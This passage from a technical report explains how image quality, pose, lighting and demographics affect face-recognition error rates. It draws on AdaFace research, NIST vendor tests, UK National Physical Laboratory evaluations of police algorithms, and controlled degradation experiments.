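False matches are therefore most likely when both pictures are poor, as when investigators compare two surveillance clips. A search that compares a poor picture with good portraits is more likely to miss the right person.

Poor images also tend to produce shorter embeddings before the software scales them to length 1. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.52 between length and a standard score of visual quality, on 1,534 training pictures, some artificially degraded. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) reports only 0.10, on 1,000 pictures from another set, with a quality score that measures how stable the embedding is. The two studies used different networks, pictures and definitions of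 quality, so their results do not contradict each other. But they show that length is an unreliable sign of quality, and the cosine does not depend on length anyway.

### Training on faces that nobody could identify

Some training pictures contain no usable information about who the person is. The network can't reliably identify the people in them, so the loss on these pictures stays high and training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce it. Kim and colleagues argue in the AdaFace paper that the network then lowers the loss by using other features of the picture, such as the colour of the clothes or the resolution. These features don't help it recognise the same person in a new picture.

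How strongly a picture affects training depends on the loss function. With CosFace, the effect is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the share that the formula gives to the right person, so it is greatest when P is close to zero. ArcFace multiplies this by a factor that falls as the picture gets further from its centre. With the usual margin, the factor is about 1.45 at 40 degrees and 0.88 at 90 degrees. ArcFace therefore gives hard pictures somewhat less weight, but this applies to a sharp, unusual side view, which is worth learning from, as well as to an unreadable blur.

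AdaFace uses the length of the embedding to tell the two apart. For the right person, it replaces the cosine with

$$\cos(\theta_y - m\hat{z}) - (m\hat{z} + m)$$

where θ_y is again the angle to the person's centre and m is 0.4. The number ẑ describes the length of the embedding compared with others in training. It is 0 for an average length, falls to −1 at about three standard deviations below the average, rises to 1 at three above, and goes no further in either direction. At −1 the formula is the same as ArcFace's, and at 0 it is the same as CosFace's.

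The effect on training appears in the factor that multiplies 1 − P:

| Length of the embedding | Picture 40° from its centre | Picture 90° from its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Short (ẑ = −1) | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Average (ẑ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long (ẑ = 1) | 0.46 | 0.92 |

For short embeddings, which often come from poor images, a hard picture gets two thirds of the weight of an easy one. For long embeddings, it gets twice the weight. The network therefore learns more from hard pictures that are sharp than from hard ones that are blurred.

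In 2022, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 68.21% of TinyFace searches, compared with 63.89% for URL, the best earlier method listed in the paper. Both networks were trained on MS1MV2. With training on the better WebFace set, AdaFace led ArcFace by only 72.02% to 71.11%. The new margin may therefore have helped on the older data partly by protecting against bad pictures and labels.

### Artificial degradation and surveillance footage

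If poor pictures are rare in the training set, developers can make more of them. During training, Kim and colleagues randomly blacked out parts of a face, changed its colours and brightness, or shrank and re-enlarged it, each with a probability of 0.2. With AdaFace, this raised the average score on surveillance video from 40.95% to 41.82% and barely changed the scores on good pictures. With CurricularFace, an earlier loss that gives more weight to hard pictures whatever their quality, the surveillance score fell from 41.00% to 40.84%. These differences are small, but they fit the argument that degraded pictures help only if the loss can give little weight to those that have become unrecognisable.

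Real surveillance footage has the kinds of poor image quality that networks need to learn to handle, but little of it is reliably labelled with names. TinyFace provides 7,804 training pictures. BRIAR, a collection made for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provides 550,000, but they show only 577 people. A network trained on hundreds of similar frames of one person learns about the cameras but little about how faces differ.

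Further training on such a set can make a network worse at matching faces. In Narayan and Patel's comparison, three networks trained on WebFace accepted between 22.55% and 34.29% of same-person comparisons on BRIAR, at a false match rate of 0.01%. After ordinary further training on BRIAR footage, a network with the same loss function accepted 11.62%. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which adjustments for the new pictures overwrite what the network learned from the old ones.

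Newer designs protect what the network has already learned. Dilaver and Riggan freeze the original weights and add a small trainable module. They can increase the module's influence for poor pictures and reduce it for good ones. FaceMoE has three alternative blocks of weights at each stage and sends every image patch through two of them, so further training changes some blocks more than others. On BRIAR, it accepted 42.36% of same-person comparisons, the highest figure among the models Narayan and Patel compared.

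On TinyFace, FaceMoE scored 76.18%, against 71.32% for a network of the same basic type with ordinary further training. But a version of FaceMoE without the alternative blocks still scored 75.10%, so most of its lead on TinyFace must come from something other than the blocks, such as how it was trained.

### Combining video frames

When a video has one clear frame and many poor ones, averaging all their embeddings lets the poor frames outweigh the clear one. With the embeddings from the example above, the average of one good frame of Alice and four poor ones scores only 0.53 against her good portrait.

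In their study of unrecognisable faces, Deng and colleagues weight each frame by its distance from the crowded cluster, calculated as 1 minus the cosine. The good frame gets a weight of 1 and each poor frame 0.06. Using these weights directly raises the score to 0.98. On IJB-C's image sets, their weighting reduced verification errors by 24% compared with plain averaging.

On BRIAR, plain averaging accepted 31.70% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of 0.01%. ProxyFusion (2024), the best pooling method in Narayan and Patel's comparison, accepted 40.10%. Pooling works best when at least some frames are clear, because if every frame is dark and tiny, there is no good embedding to favour.

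### Restoring the picture first

Another approach is to repair the picture before recognition. Super-resolution programs turn a small face into a large, sharp one, but many different sharp faces shrink to the same small picture. If a pixel with a value of 120 is the average of four originals, all four could have been 120, or two could have been 60 and two 180. The program generates a likely version based on the faces it was trained on, so the added detail comes from other people.

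Dilaver and Riggan note that these programs have trouble preserving identity, and that recognition networks perform worse on generated pictures than on natural sharp ones. Narayan and Patel cite later studies which found that restoration can introduce false identity features.

Human judges can't reliably detect invented facial details. Jiang and colleagues asked at least 25 people to rate each picture in their collection of surveillance faces, including whether the face looked unnatural or contained invented content. Raters can spot a distorted eye, but they can't tell that a natural-looking eye is invented unless they know the person.

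### What has been gained and what remains

Comparing scores on easy and hard tests shows progress most clearly. The first column of scores below gives the AdaFace paper's results for its network trained on WebFace. The second gives the highest scores listed in Kim and colleagues' history, Narayan and Patel, or Dilaver and Riggan. IJB-S is surveillance footage of 202 people at a US defence site.

| Test | Measure | 2022 | 2025–2026 |
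|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Pairs judged correctly | 99.80% | 99.85% or less |
| CFP-FP, frontal against side view | Pairs judged correctly | 99.17% | 99.32% |
| TinyFace | Right person ranked first | 72.02% | 76.18% |
| IJB-S, video against one good portrait | Right person ranked first | 70.42% | 73.04% |
| IJB-S, video against video | Right person ranked first | 35.05% | 44.81% |
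| IJB-S, video against video | Right person found, with false positives held at 1% | 4.96% | 14.85% |

Scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild have barely changed since 2018 because they were already nearly perfect. The large improvements are in comparisons between surveillance videos, where the share of people found at a 1% false positive rate has tripled, but about 85% of those searches still miss the person.

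The BRIAR test is similarly hard. It compares 5,435 video clips of 260 people with good pictures of 615 people. FaceMoE missed 18.73% of same-person pairs when the threshold accepted 1% of different-person pairs, and 57.64% when it accepted 0.01%. Even the stricter threshold allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people, which is far too many for a search of millions of people.

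Dilaver and Riggan's results show the same contrast within a single network, trained on WebFace and then on TinyFace. It classified 99.79% of face pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 98.80% on CFP-FP. It ranked the right person first in 75.86% of TinyFace searches, but in only 19.94% of searches on SurvFace, a set of low-resolution surveillance faces. With false positives held at 10%, it found 6.72% of the people in SurvFace.

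These are developers' own tests of research networks. Commercial systems may do better, but no system can reach 100% on such sets because some pictures contain too little information for even a human examiner to identify the person. The scores do not distinguish these misses from the ones a better network could avoid.

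## How much do error rates rise in government tests when the photographs get worse?

Government laboratories test the commercial software that police forces and border agencies buy, and error rates are much higher when the photographs are poor. In tests that NIST published in 2021, the best algorithms missed about one person in a thousand when searching with good police portraits. With pictures from self-service travel kiosks, even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above one in five.

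### The photographs in NIST's tests

NIST long ran these tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but has since split them into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), for software that matches faces, and a separate evaluation for software that analyses images, for example by rating their quality. Developers send NIST a finished program, which NIST runs without altering or retraining. The testers can't see how the program works, so their results show how often it fails on each kind of photograph but rarely why.

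In their 2021 update, Grother and colleagues used six kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Where it comes from | How it differs from a good portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Police booking, with an attendant present | Very little |
| Webcam | Desktop camera, also in police detention | Lower quality |
| Profile | Police booking | Head turned 90 degrees |
| Visa | Immigration application | Very little |
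| Border lane | Airport immigration lane | Strays well outside the portrait standard |
| Kiosk | Self-service machine for registered travellers | Face often cut off at the edge or tilted steeply down |

NIST searches a gallery of frontal mugshots for matches to the webcam and profile pictures. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), it had 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people, 3.2 million webcam pictures and 200,000 profile pictures. For the border-lane and kiosk pictures, it searches a gallery of visa-style portraits. ROC (2025), an American developer, says this gallery holds portraits of 1.6 million people.

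The kiosk pictures are the hardest of the six because they were not taken with face recognition in mind. When a traveller looks down at the screen, the face is tilted steeply downward (a large pitch angle), and when a traveller stands too close or to one side, the edge of the frame cuts off part of the face.

### How many people the algorithms missed

The table gives miss rates from the 2019 and 2021 reports. The mugshot searches used a gallery of 12 million people with one photograph each.

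| Search with | Threshold setting | Share missed | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | None, but the right person must rank first | 0.13% | NEC-2, late 2018 |
| Mugshots | None, but the right person must rank first | 0.37% | Microsoft-5, late 2018 |
| Mugshots | False positives in one search in 1,000 | 3% to 5% | SenseTime-004 and NEC-3, early 2021 |
| Mugshots | False positives in one search in 1,000 | More than 8% | Twelve other leading algorithms, early 2021 |
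| Kiosk pictures | None stated | Often above 20% | The more accurate algorithms, early 2021 |

The kiosk figure is a round number from the summary of the 2021 report, which gives no threshold for it, so the gap between 0.1% and 20% is only a rough guide to how much harder these pictures are to match. The leading algorithms have also improved since these tests. The figures are better evidence that photo quality matters a great deal than of how often a current system fails.

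The first two rows leave out some bad photographs. When NIST's staff looked at the remaining misses, they found side views, objects that were not faces, and clerical errors that had put one person's picture under another's name. Excluding these lowered NEC-2's miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of the apparent misses on "mugshots" were not failures on frontal portraits. An operator whose database contains the same kinds of mistake would see a miss rate closer to 0.31%.

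Later announcements mostly give rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in most of NIST's identification tests, including every kind of mugshot search. A ranking doesn't show how many people the winning algorithm missed.

Press reports also need careful reading. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, from February 2023, reports that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". Twelve million is the usual size of NIST's mugshot gallery, but the number of searches is much smaller (154,549 in the 2019 report). Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether the remaining 0.12% should be compared with the 0.13% in the table or with the 3% to 5%.

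NIST also prints its rates as proportions. A false positive identification rate of 0.0025 means a false positive in one search in 400, or 0.25%. Writing it as 0.0025% would understate the rate by a factor of 100.

### Why good photographs still produce misses

In the mugshot rows, the threshold can matter as much as the photograph. Grother and colleagues found that, in the 12-million-person gallery, raising the threshold for the two best algorithms added few misses until false positives fell to about one in 400 searches. Beyond that point, misses rose quickly. Some same-person pairs score low because one picture is poor or many years old, while twins, siblings and look-alikes produce high scores for different people. Once the two groups of scores overlap, no threshold separates them. Some of the high "false" scores come from people enrolled twice under different names, an error that better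 face recognition could not fix.

Poor photographs therefore raise error rates most at strict thresholds, where the right person may still rank first but score too low to count as a match.

### Side views and other bad angles

Recognition of faces in profile has improved most clearly. In both the 2019 and the 2021 reports, algorithms from only a few developers could match a 90-degree profile with a gallery of frontal photographs almost as accurately as the best algorithms of about 2010 matched two frontal photographs. NIST's testers called this a long-sought milestone.

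Patrick Grother, who leads the tests, gave newer examples in his June 2026 slides, *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*. One is the pair of John Lennon photographs that recent algorithms score as a strong match. An algorithm that Cogent submitted in 2014 gave the pair a score so low that 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would also reach it, which makes it worthless as evidence. NEC's 2014 algorithm did better, but one in 500 pairs of different people would still have scored as high.

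Grother also enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later pictures of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first with a high score for several pictures, including views turned 50 and 60 degrees, one with sunglasses and one in shadow. By 2026, algorithms also did this for a full 90-degree profile and views with 40 and 55 degrees of pitch. The software still did poorly on a few pictures. For one, his portrait was not among the top 50 candidates, for another, a single algorithm ranked it 15th, and for a third, it came first but with a weak score.

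These pictures are all of one man, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do show that current algorithms don't need a face turned towards the camera. Grother expects face recognition to work in much narrower conditions, with the head turned or tilted by no more than 5 degrees and rolled to the side by no more than 8.

Outside those conditions, false matches can increase as well as misses. The same slides show that as yaw increases, software with a fixed threshold rejects more same-person pairs and accepts more different-person pairs. Very low resolution can have the same effect. In one example, a face of 32 by 24 pixels scored highly against a picture of somebody else. This fits the finding that research networks place poor pictures of different people close together. An operator who has tested a threshold on passport photographs therefore can't assume it will prevent false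 matches as well on side views or tiny faces.

### The spread between developers

The best score in a NIST table applies to only one product. In the 2021 report, miss rates for the same kind of search ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50%, depending mainly on who made the algorithm. Only the most accurate algorithms did very well on poor pictures and on pictures taken long after enrolment.

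To test the effect of ageing, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million newer ones, taken up to 18 years later. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. A border agency using a middling algorithm would have to renew its photographs several times as often to keep errors as low.

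Versions from one developer usually differ less than products from different developers, but not always. One version NEC submitted prepared its embeddings much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. A buyer therefore can't judge how well an installed system works from the developer's name alone.

The ranking also depends on the type of photograph. In the February 2023 results, Biometric Update lists CloudWalk as the leader on profile, border-lane and kiosk pictures, and SenseTime as the leader on webcam pictures. An agency that chose its software by the mugshot results could have got a weaker product for its kiosks.

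NIST tests prototypes from developers' laboratories, but a police force may run software it bought years ago. In his 2026 slides, Grother lists using old algorithms as a risk and advises agencies to write regular replacement into their contracts. Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarises his talk as promising about 100% accuracy only if the algorithm is recent, the person is in the database, and the picture is recent, unmanipulated and free of serious pose or quality problems.

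### British police software on the same photographs

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested two police algorithms on the same pictures, which separates the effect of the software from that of the photograph. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which the Police National Database used at the time. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers an algorithm that the Home Office plans to use in its Strategic Facial Matching service.

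Both tests used photographs of 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, whom London's Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from its youth cadets. The gallery held one custody-style portrait of each volunteer and about 180,000 real custody photographs of other people. The laboratory made 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery, using four kinds of picture: custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, ordinary camera snapshots and selfies. It made another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose portraits it had left out of the gallery.

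Lighting and expression varied in every kind of picture except the custody portraits, but the pictures were otherwise good. Each had to show the whole face in focus, and there were about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 10 for a face 10 metres from the example surveillance camera. Without a threshold, Idemia's algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches and Cognitec's did so in 3,510. Two of Cognitec's three failures were searches with smartphone pictures, where the right person came second, and the third was a search with a selfie that the software couldn't process. Staff had marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures where Cognitec's first result looked odd, so an unattended system might have done slightly worse.

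The difference between the two products appeared when they also had to reject people who weren't in the gallery. The hit rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that returned the right person with a score above the threshold. The two companies' thresholds are on different scales.

| Software | Threshold | Hit rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
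| Cognitec | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| Cognitec | 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| Cognitec | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Idemia | 2010 | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Idemia | 3500 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Idemia | 7727 | 95.0% | 0.0% |

Cognitec's software had to miss about one enrolled person in 12 to avoid every false positive. Idemia's could avoid them all without missing anyone, using any threshold between 3051, its highest score for a wrong match, and 3981, its lowest score for a correct one.

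That result is less conclusive than it looks. The laboratory found the gap by looking at the test scores, so a threshold set in that gap may do worse on new pictures. Finding no false positives in 3,914 independent searches would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,300, and these searches were not independent, because many used pictures of the same person. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so an operator may need a different threshold for poorer pictures.

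A larger gallery would also produce false positives in more searches. If Cognitec's algorithm makes each comparison separately, and the chance of a false match per comparison stays the same, a threshold of 0.85 would produce false positives in roughly one search in eight in a gallery of 12 million, compared with one in 500 here.

### Live video in the street

The third British test used much less controlled images of the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports how Corsight's software performed on recordings from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Live systems compare each passing face with a gallery of wanted people, called a watchlist, and alert an officer to a possible match.

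Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The police had asked the volunteers to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. Some wore sunhats or sunglasses. The laboratory searched for them in a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, first with their portraits included and then without.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | False positive identification rate |
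|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% |

At threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, the software missed about one walk in nine. At the listed thresholds that produced no false positives, the hit rates were 100% for Idemia on still pictures, 91.9% for Cognitec on the same pictures and 83.1% for Corsight on video. The gap between Idemia and Cognitec, 8.1 percentage points, is almost as large as the 8.8-point gap between Cognitec on good photographs and Corsight on street video. The laboratory did not run any one algorithm on both kinds of image, so it is unclear how much of the second gap comes from the video and how much from the software.

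Police watchlists have so far been much smaller than 180,000. The laboratory therefore divided the false positive rate by 10 for a watchlist of 18,000 and by 100 for one of 1,800, which gives about one false alert in 5,700 passers-by and one in 57,000 at threshold 55. It extrapolated these rates from seven false alerts involving three volunteers. The standard error of the original 0.17% is 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice the estimate or a small fraction of it.

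The hit rate also varied between deployments, from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus. This variation was statistically significant and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. The laboratory could not fully separate the two effects, because more Black volunteers attended at Piccadilly Circus than elsewhere. All five days were bright and sunny, so the tests did not measure the effect of rain or darkness.

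### Differences between groups of people

When the threshold was low enough to produce false matches, all three products made more of them for some groups than for others. The table compares the products at thresholds where their overall false positive rates were similar. Corsight's threshold in this comparison is well below the 55 used in practice.

| Software and threshold | Everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
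|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Corsight, 40 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Idemia's differences at this threshold were small enough to be due to chance, but Cognitec's and Corsight's were not. The products look much alike from their overall rates, yet a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the gallery was more than twice as likely to return a false match with Cognitec's software as with Idemia's.

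At Cognitec's threshold of 0.90, the hit rate was also unequal, at 97.9% for Asian, 91.3% for White and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed the unequal false positives in this test but increased misses, most of all for Black volunteers. Idemia's software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, so the laboratory judged it fair within that range.

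Better photographs alone would probably not remove these differences, because Cognitec's differences appeared in good ones. NIST has found similar differences in photographs from immigration applications. Grother's slides give results for one Innovatrics verification algorithm, with a threshold meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

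In a search of police records, a false match mainly affects the enrolled person, who may become a suspect. Who is affected therefore depends on the mix of people the police search for as well as on the algorithm. With equal numbers of searches for men and women from each ethnic group, and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates from Cognitec's software. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the searches to match the mix of people whom police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9%, while White men's rose from 4% to 29%.

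In live recognition, a false match can lead an officer to stop the wrong person. National police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false alert rate of about one in 1,900 overall but about one in 370 for Black women, and judged that threshold unfair. At a threshold of 55 it found no statistically significant difference between groups, but the test was very unlikely to detect one. The published rates imply that one Black woman, who walked past about ten times, set off five of the seven false alerts.

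## What do experiments that change one factor at a time show?

A picture from a self-service kiosk may be tilted, cropped and badly lit at once, so NIST's results can't show which fault caused a missed match. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time in pictures of the same faces. They usually do this with synthetic faces, artificially degraded images and open-source networks instead of real footage and police software.

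### Damaged copies of synthetic faces

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, studied the kinds of damage found in pictures that police publish when seeking help to identify suspects. They used StyleGAN3, an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr, to create 50,000 artificial faces. A second program labelled each face by sex, race and age. They then removed young children and pictures that the editing software could not process, which left 44,438 faces.

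Each trial used a gallery of 167 undamaged face images and 167 probe images, 83 of which showed somebody in the gallery and 84 of which did not. An ArcFace network compared each probe with the whole gallery, and the software returned every face that passed a fixed threshold recommended by its developers. The researchers ran 256 trials with fresh random samples and varied five factors one at a time.

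| Factor | What they did to the picture | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Multiplied every pixel value by a constant | 0.25 to 4 |
| Brightness | Added a constant to every pixel value | 25 to 100, on a scale of 255 |
| Motion blur | Averaged pixels along a horizontal line | 20 to 100 pixels |
| Pose | Redrew the face at another angle with the generator | Five steps each way, not measured in degrees |
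| Resolution | Shrank the picture and enlarged it again | 64% down to 1% of the original size |

Cuellar and colleagues plot the error rates as curves and give few exact figures. The false negative rate rose with image degradation, most steeply for blur and low resolution and much less for brightness and contrast. The false positive rate followed an upside-down U, peaking near the undegraded image. Low contrast and high brightness could still produce many false positives, while pose changes produced fewer. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate.

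The researchers appear to count each comparison with a gallery face separately, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean at least one false match in about 15% of searches of their 167-face gallery.

### Why false positives fell as the pictures got worse

The gallery pictures were all clean, so damage to the probe made its embedding less similar to all of them, including those of look-alikes. Suppose a clean probe of Alice scores 0.75 against her own gallery picture and 0.52 against a look-alike's, and the threshold is 0.5. The system returns both people, and the look-alike is a false positive. If blur lowers the scores to 0.30 and 0.35, the system returns nobody, which removes the false positive but also misses Alice.

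Cuellar and colleagues warn that false positives are most likely when the picture looks good, which is also when investigators are least likely to question a match. But they write in their discussion section that false positives increase with image damage, which contradicts their results.

A search without a threshold would rank the look-alike first, because 0.35 is higher than 0.30. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, measured this kind of error using MORPH, a collection of booking photographs. They searched only for people who were in the gallery and counted an error whenever somebody else ranked first. Such errors were rare with clean probes. With an ArcFace network, the error rate for both Black and White women exceeded 1% at the strongest blur and 10% when the researchers shrank the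 probes from 224 to 28 pixels across.

In that experiment, the strangers' scores barely changed, while the right person's score fell below them. Cuellar's false positives could still decline at a fixed threshold, because only the highest few of the strangers' scores have to fall. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this from real photographs. For a small network trained on ordinary pictures, the false match rate among people labelled African was 0.74% at full resolution, 0.77% when the probe was shrunk to 56 pixels, and 0.33% at 28 pixels.

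Damaging the probe image can therefore reduce false positives in a system with a threshold but increase them in a police search that always returns a top candidate. Because these three tests damaged only the probe, they don't cover comparisons between two poor pictures, where crowded embeddings make false matches more likely.

### Results by sex and race

In the synthetic-face experiment, false positive rates tended to be higher for Black people, especially Black women, and were often lowest for White men. Asian and Black women generally had the highest false negative rates. As image damage increased, the differences between groups shrank for false positives and grew for false negatives.

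Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even under the worst conditions and for the most affected groups. They recommend it as an investigative tool if it is properly validated and regulated. Their comparison lists these error rates:

| Type of error | Face recognition | Fingerprints | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
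| False positives | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| False negatives | 0.06% | 7.5% | 0.37% |

The face recognition figures come from NIST tests on good photographs. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found problems with the methods of the studies behind the table. Their own experiment did not include fingerprint or firearm examiners, so it cannot show that face recognition keeps its advantage when the evidence is poor.

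### Skin brightness and exposure

One camera setting affects different skin tones differently, so adding the same amount of brightness to every picture does not reproduce its effect. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured skin brightness in MORPH photographs of 2,798 White and 5,929 Black women. They studied only women to avoid the effects of beards. They used software to isolate the skin pixels and convert them to grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), then took the median as the brightness of the face.

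An ArcFace-type network then compared pictures of the same woman. The average score was about 0.72 for White women and 0.76 for Black women, so at a given threshold the system would tend to miss White women more often. The researchers measured the gap as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' average scores and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The gap was initially about 0.52, or half a standard deviation. The researchers then selected equal numbers of picture pairs from each group under three conditions.

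| Condition | Pairs per group | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's two pictures differ in median brightness by no more than 1 | 1,000 | 46.8% |
| Neither picture has skin tones clustered around a single brightness, and at least one has three or more clusters | 3,000 | 57.6% |
| No picture has a single cluster, and a White woman's two pictures closely match a Black woman's two in their range of skin tones | 1,000 | 30.6% |

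Average scores rose for both groups under all three conditions. Under the first, they reached 0.751 for White women and 0.771 for Black women.

Exposure and skin tone interact in pictures with only one cluster. In 40% of such pictures of White women, at least a quarter of the skin pixels were brighter than 240, where overexposure hides facial detail. Black women's single clusters lay at the bright end less often, and some lay at the dark end, between 30 and 90.

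Suppose a simple camera records one woman's skin at 150 and another's, which reflects half as much light, at 75. Doubling the exposure raises the second value to 150 but pushes the first to the maximum of 255, where differences between neighbouring patches disappear. Halving the original exposure gives 75 and about 38, which leaves fewer brightness levels to record the darker skin. Pangelinan and colleagues therefore recommend checking, when the picture is taken, that every face is well lit and that different pictures of the same person are similarly lit.

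Between 42% and 69% of the original gap remained. The experiment used existing photographs and did not relight any faces, so lighting may not explain the whole improvement. For example, two pictures with the same brightness may also come from the same camera.

Their experiment compared only pictures of the same woman, so it can't explain differences in false matches. Pangelinan and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, which found more false matches when two strangers' pictures were both overexposed or both underexposed, and fewer when the exposures differed greatly.

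### Gaps that image quality does not explain

Differences in false matches persist when researchers reduce everybody's resolution equally. In their test at a fixed threshold, Luevano and colleagues used a collection of real photographs that labels people as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. These are the false match rates for their network trained on ordinary pictures:

| Resolution of the probe | African | Indian | Asian | Caucasian |
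|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.74% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.07% |
| 28 pixels | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

Each group had only about 3,000 different-person comparisons, so a rate of 0.07% means two false matches, and the exact ratios are uncertain. But the African group had the highest false-match rate at every resolution and for every version of the network tested. Training on shrunken faces did not consistently reduce the inequality.

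In Bhatta and colleagues' searches with clean pictures, the scores for right and wrong people were furthest apart for Black men and closest together for Black women. The order stayed the same when the researchers used equal numbers of people and pictures from each group. Poor exposure of dark skin doesn't explain these results either, because if that were the main cause, Black men should also have done badly. In badly damaged pictures, the gap between men and women was much larger than between Black and White people.

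### The 2023 forensic line-up

Accuracy was much lower in an earlier experiment. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) gave networks a probe image and six portraits, one of which showed the same person. They chose the other five for their resemblance to that person. On real photographs, FaceNet, a network from 2015, picked the right portrait 73.1% of the time, and ArcFace did so 82.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

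The researchers contrasted these results with published accuracies of 95% to 99%, but the line-up is a harder task. In their tests with synthetic faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the wrong portraits looked less like the right person. Much of the apparent drop could therefore come from the choice of similar faces rather than from lower picture quality.

They also varied the scene, using commercial software to create 200,000 pictures of 8,000 synthetic people.

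| Probe | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| No added difficulty | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Dark glasses, a mask or both | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Head turned or tilted more than 30 degrees | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| All three difficulties | 63.1% | 88.4% |

The paper gives 73.1% as FaceNet's baseline for these tests, but that is its score on real photographs. The table uses FaceNet's score on synthetic faces instead, so that all the rows are comparable.

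The newer network lost 7.2 percentage points when all three difficulties were present, compared with 12.4 for FaceNet. The gap between White and Black people also fell, from 5 points to 0.4. Commercial algorithms have since improved further, and Idemia's made no ranking errors on good pictures in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The 63.1% result came from an early network, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a modern police system.

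ArcFace lost 7.2 points when the three difficulties occurred together, but its losses from each one separately add up to only 5.7. Experiments that change one factor at a time can therefore underestimate the loss in pictures with several faults. Cuellar and colleagues left combined effects for future work.

### Which factors do the most harm?

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the widest range of factors. It applies 20 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths, to Labeled Faces in the Wild and tests 19 open-source networks. The table gives the average percentage of face pairs that two of these networks judged correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

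| Damage | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.83% |
| Brightness | 99.05% | 99.73% |
| Pixelation | 98.46% | 99.80% |
| Motion blur | 95.04% | 94.09% |
| Contrast | 92.92% | 99.10% |
| Random noise | 93.21% | 87.68% |
| Black and white specks | 88.90% | 87.13% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 88.31% | 87.34% |

No common scale makes a strong blur equivalent to, say, a 40-degree turn of the head, so any ranking depends on how severe each test was. Taken together, the experiments suggest this order, from most to least harmful:

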